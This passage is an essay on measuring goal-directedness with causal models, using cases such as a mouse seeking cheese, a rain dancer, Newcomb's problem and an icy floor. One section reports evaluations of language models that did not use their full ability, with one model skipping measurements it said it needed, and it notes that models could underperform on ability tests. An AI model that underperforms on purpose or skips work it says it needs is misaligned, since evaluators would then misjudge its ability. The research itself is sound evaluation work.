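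For a single decision, zero capacity implies zero MEG. Suppose the agent has observed s, and the capacity from its action to the target, given s, is zero. Then the mutual information between action and target is zero even if the agent takes every action with positive probability, so P(t | d, s) is the same for every action d. All actions then have the same expected utility under any utility function of the target, and the predictor is uniform over actions. If this holds for every observation that can occur, MEG is zero.

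Positive capacity makes a positive score possible but does not guarantee one. If the capacity is positive for some observation that can occur, at least two actions lead to different probabilities for the target, so some utility function makes one action better than another. A policy that is optimal for that utility function scores above zero, but the uniform policy still scores zero.

One has to calculate the capacity separately for each observation. If one averages over both positions of the cheese, the capacity from the mouse's move to getting the cheese is zero, but the mouse that sees the cheese and follows it scores 0.69. Janzing and colleagues describe the same effect with a variable that is 1 exactly when two independent coin tosses differ. Changing one coin doesn't affect the variable's overall probabilities, but it always changes the variable once the other coin is fixed. Salge and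 colleagues likewise note that empowerment can vanish when one ignores the state of the world.

Taking into account more than the agent observes causes the opposite mistake. If the mouse can't see the cheese, the capacity is still 0.69 when calculated separately for each position of the cheese. But the mouse can't match its moves to the position, so every policy gets the cheese half the time and scores zero for goal-directedness towards getting it.

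The capacity also depends on whose probabilities one uses. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the effects the agent believes they have. A voter who is convinced that every election is decided by a single vote has high subjective empowerment over the result but almost no objective empowerment.

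## Agents that try to affect something and cannot

Psychologists sometimes measure motivation by how long people persist at an impossible task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* describes the anagram persistence test, in which people rearrange letters to make words, but some sets of letters don't make any word. A person who spends ten minutes on an unsolvable anagram is clearly trying to solve it. But nothing they do affects whether they solve it, so their MEG for solving it is zero, the same as if they had spent the ten minutes doodling.

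The main objection to the influence requirement is that an agent can try to do something it cannot do. This challenges premise 2 of the argument for the requirement, that a goal a system cannot affect gives no reason to expect one action more than another. The premise is true of a system that knows what its actions do, but someone who mistakenly thinks the letters make a word will predictably keep rearranging them. Premise 1, that pursuing a goal means acting for the sake of an effect on it, can survive the objection if the agent only has to expect the effect.

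### Goals that do not exist

The problem is much older than MEG. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose in a way that applied equally to animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, and they defined a goal as an end state in which the object comes into "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition. They also held that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time.

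This definition allows for failure. In one example, a patient with cerebellar disease tries to carry a glass of water to their mouth. The hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. The patient still has a purpose, and both the glass and the mouth are present to guide the hand.

The definition is harder to apply to someone who searches an attic for a letter that burned years ago. There is no letter to reach a correlation with or receive signals from. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal object. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the definition leaves "correlation" unexplained, and he took it to mean that two objects or events stand in some mutual relationship. That reading doesn't make the definition fit the searcher, since nobody can stand in a mutual relationship with something that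 doesn't exist.

Wimsatt writes in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that Taylor, Israel Scheffler and other critics objected largely to the "black box" assumptions behind this approach, which describes an object only by its inputs and outputs. In the attic example, the person is searching for the letter because of what they believe, and a description of their movements leaves this out. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves wrote that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, because we select a purpose and not a set of movements. If so, the searcher has a purpose whether or not the letter exists.

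One way to repair such definitions is to say that a system has a goal if it would reach that goal under suitable conditions. MEG already does some of this, because it compares what would follow from each available action. Suppose the cheese is in the left room on 70 per cent of days and in the right room on the others, and a mouse that can't tell which room has the cheese always goes left. The mouse scores 0.69, and the days on which it finds nothing don't lower its score. But if neither room ever had cheese, no action would lead to cheese, and the score would be zero.

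Rajcic and Søgaard also describe the approach of *Mistakes in action*, a 2025 paper by Jonathan Hill and colleagues. By their summary, Hill and colleagues think that goal-directed behaviour comes from "normative patterns of action", not from specific goals or states of the environment, and warn against confusing goal-directedness with the explanations people offer for it. On a view like this, the attic search could presumably count as goal-directed because it follows the pattern of a proper search. MEG can detect such a pattern only if a goal that the searcher can influence predicts it.

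### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard also use three cases of this kind against MEG itself. They first remove the cheese from the mouse's row of squares. All ways of moving are then equally good, and so optimal, which makes a mouse that wanders at random look the same as one pursuing cheese. They conclude that, unless the definition is qualified, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

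Next they replace the mouse with a stone that wants cheese. Since the stone can't move, its random behaviour is the same as its optimal behaviour. Finally, they replace the cheese with a black hole, so the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They accept that Proposition 3.3 may already deal with the stone. They say that whether it deals with the black hole depends on how one sets up the model, since the two moves could lead to different states with the same utility.

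It is easy to calculate the scores. Let reaching the cheese or the black hole be worth +1 and failing to reach it −1.

| Case | Expected utility of every policy | Highest MEG any policy can get |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, no cheese | −1 | 0 |
| Stone, cheese elsewhere | −1 | 0 |
| Mouse, black hole | +1 | 0 |

In each case only one expected utility is attainable, so the only predictor is the uniform policy and the score is zero. This is true however the graph is drawn. If there is an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate, Proposition 3.3 doesn't apply, but the score is still zero because both moves are equally good, as with the disconnected lift button. Rewarding the mouse for entering the black hole from the left could give a positive score, but that would be a different goal.

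An agent's MEG towards something it can't influence is zero. MEG counts only how much better a goal predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does, and in this case the goal's prediction is itself a uniform guess. A measure that counted how many of an agent's actions are optimal would make every agent goal-directed towards what it can't influence, because every action would be optimal.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point in a footnote. Zero is the lowest possible MEG score, but here it is also the highest that any behaviour could get. All behaviours are therefore equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. Similarly, everyone who takes an exam with no questions gets 0 marks out of 0, which doesn't mean they did well or badly. If we read MEG as evidence, each run multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking cheese by e⁰ = 1, so we learn nothing about whether it wants cheese,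 however long we watch.

### What a score of zero can mean

An agent can also score zero for an outcome it could easily influence. The table compares four mice, with cheese worth +1 and no cheese worth −1.

| Mouse | Attainable expected utilities | Entropy of its policy | MEG | Highest possible MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left, but there is no cheese | −1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a smell that is equally likely to come from either side, wherever the cheese is | 0 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
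| Sees the cheese, but moves at random | −1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sees the cheese, but always goes left | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

When there is no cheese, the mouse has no influence over whether it gets any. The mouse that follows the smell has some influence, because its move decides whether it gets the cheese, but nothing it observes can help it do better than chance. It may be trying as hard as any mouse could. The mouse that moves at random could get the cheese every time but doesn't use its influence. The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese as often as a random mouse would, though its moves aren't random. It may want something else on the left, or it may just have a habit.

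Anyone who reports a score of zero should therefore also report the highest possible score. If that is also zero, the experiment could not have revealed the goal, whatever the agent did. If it is 0.69, the agent could have shown that it wanted the cheese but didn't. In that case, the entropy of the policy distinguishes random behaviour from regular behaviour that has some other explanation.

MacDermott and colleagues write that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. They are discussing goals that an observer doesn't think to measure, but the same caution applies equally well to goals that an agent can't affect. That caution is hard to reconcile with their statement that a system "can never be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect". Their proof supports only the weaker claim that behaviour provides no evidence of such a goal when one predicts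 that behaviour from the true effects of each action.

An agent that cannot affect what it wants may still show that it has a goal through something it can affect. Suppose a mouse found cheese in one of four rooms yesterday and keeps going back to that room, although someone has since taken the cheese away. The mouse scores zero for getting cheese but the maximum, log 4 ≈ 1.39, for being in that room. It is evidently after something there, but to conclude that it is after cheese, one has to know that it believes the cheese is still there.

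### The rain dancer

This example, worked out from the published definitions, shows how much can depend on an agent's beliefs. Someone does a rain dance whenever there is a drought and never during a wet spell. Half of all days fall in droughts and half in wet spells. The dancer wants rain during a drought and dry weather during a wet spell, so the utility is 1 when the next day's weather is what they want and 0 otherwise.

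The chance of rain the next day is 0.1 in a drought and 0.5 in a wet spell, whether or not anyone dances, but the dancer believes that dancing adds 0.3 in either case.

| Weather so far | Dance, true value | No dance, true value | Dance, believed value | No dance, believed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wet spell | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The true causal graph has no arrow from the dance to the rain. Dancing and not dancing have the same expected utility in both kinds of weather, so every predictor assigns them equal probabilities and the score is zero.

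The graph that the dancer believes in does have that arrow. Dancing is better by 0.3 in a drought and worse by 0.3 in a wet spell, so dancing only in droughts is the one optimal policy. The predictor does what the dancer does with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−0.3β))

which is 0.95 at β = 10 and 0.998 at β = 20. The score therefore approaches log 2 = 0.69, the maximum for two actions. As with real influence, the size of the believed effect doesn't matter.

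Using the dancer's beliefs doesn't help if the modeller gets the goal wrong. Suppose the modeller assumes that the dancer always wants rain. The dancer would expect rain with probability 0.4 after dancing in a drought and 0.5 after not dancing in a wet spell, or 0.45 on average. Someone who danced on randomly chosen days would expect 0.25 in droughts and 0.65 in wet spells, which also averages 0.45. The score for this goal is therefore zero. A person with these beliefs who always wanted rain would dance every day, rather than only in droughts.

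### Scoring an agent by its beliefs

One could turn this into a general measure by putting the agent's own expectations into the formula for the predictor:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E_believed[U | d, s]) / Z(s)

One would still test the predictions on what the agent actually observes and does. The influence requirement then becomes that a system scores zero for any goal it believes it cannot affect.

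Belief-relative scoring gives the right answer for the rain dancer, the attic search and the mouse that goes back to yesterday's room. It is also closer to Dennett's intentional stance, which relies on beliefs as well as desires. It also stops counting some side effects as goals. A mouse that always goes right, where the cheese always is, scored 0.69 for leaving footprints there. If the mouse doesn't know that it leaves footprints, it can't expect its move to affect how many there are on the right, so its belief-relative score for them is zero.

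The disadvantage is that one has to know what the agent believes. An observer who is free to make up the beliefs can fit any goal to almost any behaviour. To see this for a single decision, take a goal whose utility runs from 0 to 1 and suppose that the agent takes every action with positive probability. Now suppose it believes that

E_believed[U | d, s] = 1 + (1/β) · log π(d | s)

with β large enough to keep all these values between 0 and 1. Putting them into the formula for the predictor gives π itself, so the score is log n minus the policy's entropy, whatever the goal was.

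An agent gets this same score when the target is its own actions and everything it observed. The rain dancer scores 0.69 for raising the price of gold if they believe that dancing raises it in a drought and lowers it in a wet spell. Any agent can get a positive score in this way, except one that acts uniformly at random. Dennett made up beliefs of this kind for the lectern.

We also cannot separate an agent's beliefs from its desires by looking at its behaviour alone. Someone who wanted every drought and wet spell to continue, and who believed that dancing kept the rain away, would dance on exactly the same days as the rain dancer.

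Evidence for a belief has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An observer can ask a rain dancer what they believe, find out what their teachers told them, or look at their other choices. Someone who really believes that dancing brings rain should take in the washing before they start. A belief that the observer made up to fit the dancing usually doesn't predict other choices like this.

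Even if an agent has real beliefs, it may not share the observer's concepts. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. To calculate the mouse's belief-relative score for cheese, the observer would first have to decide whether a belief about something yellow counts as a belief about cheese.

It seems best to keep the two scores separate. The score from the true graph is evidence about whether an agent is steering an outcome, while the belief-relative score is evidence about whether the agent is trying to. The belief-relative score can be no better than the evidence for the agent's beliefs. Researchers can sometimes avoid having to work out those beliefs by giving the agent the influence it lacked and seeing what it does.

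### An outcome that would have happened anyway

An agent can also bring about an outcome without having any influence over it. Suppose a watchman locks a gate at nine every evening, and a timer locks it at ten if it is still open. The gate will be locked at midnight whatever the watchman does, so he scores zero for that outcome, like the agent whom a caretaker would have taken to the terrace anyway. Unlike the rain dancer, he is right about what his action does, because he does lock the gate every night.

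The watchman scores 0.69 for the narrower target of having the gate locked at half past nine, because that depends entirely on him. His score for midnight is zero only if the timer never fails. With a timer that fails one night in a thousand, the gate is locked at midnight with probability 1 if he locks it and 0.999 if he doesn't. That tiny difference is enough to raise his midnight score from 0 to 0.69.

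His belief-relative score for having the gate locked at midnight depends on what he believes about the timer. The score is 0.69 if he has never heard of it, and zero if he knows about it and trusts it completely. Zero seems right in the second case, because he must have some other reason for locking up, such as keeping the gate locked between nine and ten or meeting the terms of his job.

### Effort and ability in language models

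Most agents that fail at a task have some ability to do it, and one can try to measure how much of the failure is due to a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* reports tests of this kind, run in March and April 2025 on eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height.

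To test how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of an agent that made similar errors and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. The average height of its towers is an estimate of what the model could achieve by fully using its ability. The goal-directedness score is the model's actual gain over random choice, divided by the simulated agent's gain.

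For example, with five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average total height of 17.5 cm. Suppose that a model's measuring errors would limit it to 17 cm and that it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is

(16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75

The last half centimetre, from 17 to 17.5, doesn't count against it, because the model isn't able to get that far.

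No model clearly used its full ability on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a harder task, building two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and carried on without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

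The score differs from ordinary performance. In a task that combined planning with building, the environment replaced 20 per cent of the actions with random ones, and no model did the task perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high scores, because they built about as well as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building on its own but did no better than the others on the combined task, so their scores were lower.

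The researchers also added a line to the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Encouragement presumably doesn't make a model better at measuring, so this suggests that part of the gap was due to lack of effort. But even the encouraged model did far worse than it could have.

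In a test of persistence similar to the one with anagrams, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell down when it reached a certain height, and the model could then start again or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild roughly matched their goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models.

This assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it underperforms equally on the small tasks and the larger one, its measured ability will be too low and its score too high. A model may also be pursuing another goal. For example, the researchers point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which would discourage it from taking many measurements.

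Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure of this kind could in theory handle the stone and the black hole. However, adjusting for ability helps only when the agent has some ability, and the stone can do no better than random, so its score is again 0/0.

### Beliefs in language models

If we could read an agent's beliefs from inside it, we wouldn't have to make them up. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about finding goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and the classifiers did no better than chance. But failing to find goals in a network's weights doesn't rule out finding beliefs in its activity while it works on a task.

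In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to find its way to a goal square in grids of five sizes and six wall densities. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and density, and ran the model ten times on each grid. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

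Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from this activity what each square contained. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average. The researchers treated the probe's output as a map of what the model believed and worked out which moves would be best on that map.

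| Grid size | Moves that were optimal on the true grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. On these figures, only about 5 per cent of all moves were wrong on both the true grid and the decoded map.

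That figure needs some caution because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make many of its mistakes look optimal. The decoded map accounted for 88.4 per cent of mistakes in grids with few walls, but 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids, where there is usually only one right move.

The decoded maps also accounted for slightly fewer of the model's moves overall than the true grid did, averaging 82.5 per cent against 86.9. One would expect the opposite if the maps showed the model's beliefs accurately and the model acted on those beliefs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this may be because they chose only the single most likely square for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidates for each, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But this brings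 back the problem of made-up beliefs. If a move needs to be optimal for only one of the candidates, adding candidates will let more moves pass. One would have to know how often random moves pass the same test.

Some of the errors in the maps may come from the probe rather than the model. On 11 × 11 grids, this probe identified 75.7 per cent of squares, while a simpler linear probe identified 39.1 per cent from the same activity. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. The model's moves did not change when the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the places where they had read it. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or immediately before it gives its move.

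Arghal and colleagues also found that the model sometimes picked up keys that were useless. In some grids it had to fetch a key to open a door, which it did every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, there were two equally short routes to the goal, one of them with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. They conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. It may act as if the key will help it reach the goal, or it may have come to treat picking up keys as a goal in itself, and its moves in these grids fit either explanation.

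## Agents that act on correlations: Newcomb's problem

Unlike the rain dancer, who is wrong about what dancing causes, some agents know exactly what their actions cause and still act for the sake of something those actions indicate but don't cause. If these agents are pursuing a goal, premise 1 of the argument for the influence requirement is false, because they are not acting for the sake of an effect. MacDermott and colleagues call the causal view of goals common but not universal, citing Paul Weirich's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Causal Decision Theory*, which is about a long dispute over this kind of agent.

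The dispute centres on a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty. Its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, and the player knows all this.

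Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is the one with the highest value of

E[U | D = d, observations]

One-boxers find the million 99 per cent of the time, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 · 1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = $11,000. The player should therefore take one box.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and so replaces observing the action with forcing it:

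E[U | do(D = d), observations]

The player's choice cannot change what is in the closed box. If p is the probability that the box holds the million, one-boxing is worth p · $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p · $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose one. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, describes the disagreement as one about motives. Should we act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or is it enough that our action is highly correlated with something desirable? He argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the question.

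### Scoring the choice at the boxes

To calculate MEG, one needs a graph that explains how the predictor can be so accurate when the choice comes too late to affect the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives one in which the player's disposition to one-box or two-box affects both the prediction and the choice, which then determine the money. Suppose that the choice is the decision variable, that the disposition is its parent, and that the prediction matches the disposition with probability 0.99. The table gives the expected payoffs.

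| Disposition | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| To one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| To two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential decision theory compares the $990,000 in the first row with the $11,000 in the second, because a player's choice is evidence of their disposition. MEG compares the two payoffs within each row, because its predictors take the parents of the decision as given. Applying MEG's definition to this table gives the scores below.

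A player disposed to one-box has a 0.99 chance that the closed box is full, whichever choice they make, and a player disposed to two-box has a 0.01 chance. Every predictor is therefore uniform, and every player scores zero for the box's content. Choice and content are still strongly correlated, as with the umbrella and the rain. If half the players have each disposition and all of them act on it, the mutual information between choice and content is 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69.

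Measured by total money, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both rows. A player who always one-boxes scores 0.69, because a predictor with a very large negative β predicts this choice. A player who always two-boxes also scores 0.69. The signed score is +0.69 for the two-boxer and −0.69 for the one-boxer, so someone who nearly always leaves with a million dollars appears to be trying to lose money. These scores would be the same if the open box held only one cent.

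MEG's formula contains E[U | d, s], which conditions on the action, as evidential decision theory does. But here conditioning on the action has the same result as forcing it, because s includes all the direct causes of the choice. Once these are known, the choice gives no further information about anything except its own effects.

Ellery Eells used similar reasoning to argue that even evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this "tickle defence" assumes that players know the beliefs and desires that cause their choice. They therefore learn nothing new about the prediction by making the choice. Critics reply that some people don't know themselves this well.

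The same criticism applies to the graph. Arrows into a decision are supposed to show what the agent observes, so an arrow from the disposition to the choice implies that players know their own disposition, which they may not. Removing the arrow would make the choice independent of the prediction, and the graph could no longer explain the predictor's success. The scores wouldn't change, since two-boxing would still be better by $1,000.

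### Scoring the choice of policy

One can instead place the decision before the prediction. In a mechanised causal graph, each variable has an extra parent that sets how the variable depends on its other causes. For a choice, the extra parent is the player's policy. MacDermott and colleagues let the prediction depend on this policy, so they do not need a separate disposition.

Now let the decision variable be the choice of policy, and suppose the predictor identifies the policy correctly with probability 0.99. The expected payoff is $990,000 for a policy of one-boxing and $11,000 for a policy of two-boxing. These figures are the same as under evidential decision theory, but here they are effects of the decision. One-boxing is the only optimal policy, so the one-boxer scores +0.69.

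| Decision variable | Target | One-boxer's signed score | Two-boxer's signed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at the boxes | Content of the closed box | 0 | 0 |
| Choice at the boxes | Total money | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| Choice of policy | Content of the closed box | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Choice of policy | Total money | +0.69 | −0.69 |

The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right with probability q, one-boxing is the better policy when

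q · 1,000,000 > (1 − q) · 1,000,000 + 1,000

which holds for any q above 0.5005. A predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time gives the same scores as one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

Proposition 3.3 is true in both graphs. The score is zero when the decision is the choice at the boxes, because the content of the closed box is not a descendant of that choice, but it can be positive when the decision is the choice of policy, because the content is then a descendant. Newcomb's problem is therefore not a counterexample to the proposition, but a modeller has to decide which variable is the decision before applying the proposition to the million.

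### Where to place the decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues for placing the decision before the prediction. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976 and still accepts causal decision theory, but he now distinguishes making a decision from carrying it out. If the decision causes both the prediction and the later action, then under causal decision theory, the rational choice is to decide to one-box.

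His argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scan reveals whether they have the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether they drink. If the decision variable is what they do at noon, drinking only makes them ill, so someone who drinks has a signed score of −0.69 for their overall welfare. If the decision variable is what they resolve to do before midnight, and they can't go back on it, the money outweighs the illness and the score is +0.69.

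The scientist asks for an early decision, whereas Newcomb's player seems to start deliberating only at the boxes. Spohn answers that deliberation can reveal a commitment the player already had. Similarly, most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa, though they may never have thought about it. He admits that being committed all along without ever considering the matter sounds strange, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

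The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box, but irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose. This matches the table, where the one-boxer does well if we treat the policy as the decision and badly if we treat the choice at the boxes as the decision.

Placing the decision earlier can also favour actions that neither evidential nor causal decision theory recommends. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second if it predicts that the player will take only that box on seeing it full. A player who sees the million learns nothing more about the prediction by choosing, so both theories recommend taking the extra $1,000. The best policy is still to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't, which is worth $990,010 on average. A player who follows this policy and sees the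 million scores −0.69 if the decision is the choice at the boxes, but scores the maximum, log 4 = 1.39, if the decision is the choice among the four possible policies.

A modeller can sometimes tell where to place the decision by asking what the predictor responds to. MacDermott and colleagues describe measuring the effects of a choice by assigning choices to players at random, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. To measure the effects of policies, one would assign policies at random instead. If the player is a computer program and the predictor reads its code, installing a different policy before the prediction changes what goes into the closed box. A CID whose decision is the choice at the boxes can't represent this, because changing a policy in a CID can affect only the decision and its descendants. For such a program, the choice of policy is the better decision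 variable. For a person who doesn't decide until they reach the boxes, the later placement seems more accurate.

Sometimes moving the decision to the policy isn't enough. Suppose two programs with identical code must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Changing the policy of one running program doesn't change the other's, so a program that cooperates still has a signed score of −0.69 for its own payoff. It scores +0.69 only if changing its policy means changing what the shared code computes wherever it runs.

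Functional decision theory recommends choosing as if one controlled every instance of one's own decision procedure. The Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* describes a related approach, in which the output of the player's algorithm is a variable that affects both the prediction and the choice. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of dependence logical causation and concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover its effects by experiment. Calculating expected utilities for MEG requires knowing those effects.

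### Is the one-boxer after the million?

Even if we treat the choice at the boxes as the decision, one can still argue that MEG is wrong not to count the one-boxer's aim. One-boxers want the million, choose with it in mind, and get it 99 times out of 100. Oesterheld (2019) describes the dispute as one about how agents trying to achieve a goal should behave, which presupposes that agents on both sides have goals. The intentional stance also works well here, since anyone who knows that a player wants money and follows evidential decision theory can confidently predict that the player will one-box.

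The belief-relative score solves the problem for the rain dancer but not for the one-boxer. A one-boxer can agree that their choice has no effect on the closed box. Their beliefs about the effects of each action are then correct, so their belief-relative score for money is also −0.69.

Defenders of causal decision theory can reply that MEG is right, because taking one box causes nothing except the loss of $1,000. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reports their complaint that taking one box "in no way brings it about" that the million is there. On this view, a one-boxer may hope for the million but isn't steering towards it. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one-boxing is auspicious but not efficacious, and a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at signs of one. Defenders can say that if one-boxers end up richer, it is because the problem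 rewards irrational choices.

The zero for the closed box seems easier to defend than the −0.69 for money. The zero means only that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, which one-boxers can accept. The −0.69 correctly reflects that the choice costs money, but it is misleading about what the player wants, because someone who follows evidential decision theory and wants money makes the same choice as someone who follows causal decision theory and wants to lose it. Telling them apart requires knowing how the player makes decisions, and MEG assumes that everyone decides causally.

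One could drop that assumption by using evidential expected utilities in the predictors, conditioned only on what the player observes. If players can't observe their own disposition, the one-boxer would score +0.69 for the million. The person with the umbrella would still score zero for rain, because they see the clouds and taking the umbrella reveals nothing more about the weather. The measure would then require information instead of influence, and a system would score zero for any outcome if its choice reveals nothing about that outcome beyond what the system has observed.

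However, these expected utilities depend on who is choosing. In the graph with a disposition, one-boxing is evidence of the million only because players tend to follow their dispositions. If everyone chose by tossing a coin, one-boxing would not be evidence of the million. A player who always one-boxes has no record of what happens when they two-box, so the modeller would have to use other players' records and assume that those players are similar enough to this one.

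## Testing an agent by changing what it can influence

MEG scores an agent's behaviour in one environment. Kenton and colleagues proposed changing the environment and checking whether the behaviour changes. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

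Changing what an agent can influence is a recommended way to distinguish the influence it is trying to have from the influence its decisions merely happen to have. The same kind of experiment can also give influence to an agent that had none.

### Changes an agent can adapt to

In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott and colleagues describe a man, Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If someone replaced his grass with a type that needs less water, he would probably water it less. But if someone painted the grass green after he had settled on his watering habits, he wouldn't change them.

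Kenton and colleagues represent this difference with a mechanised causal graph, like the one for Newcomb's problem, in which each variable has an extra parent called its mechanism variable. The grass's mechanism is how it responds to water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's policy. An arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy means that he would water differently if the grass responded differently. An ordinary intervention, like painting the grass, sets the value of a variable without changing any mechanism. A mechanism intervention changes a mechanism, and the agent can take that change into account when it chooses a policy.

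Repeated trials show the difference between a mechanism intervention and an ordinary one. Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse in the same place many times, and the mouse learns only from earlier trials. A mechanism intervention applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it. An ordinary intervention applies to a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't adapt to it.

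### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. The mouse can't see the cheese before moving. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from D to X and another from X to U.

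If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. The experimenter can now move the cheese, or change the ice, and give the mouse time to learn.

| Chance of landing on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
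| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

A mouse that wants cheese should switch to the left when the cheese moves there. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that goes right every time, whatever the experimenter does, fails the test. If the mouse's choice has no influence on where it lands, neither direction is better.

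### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

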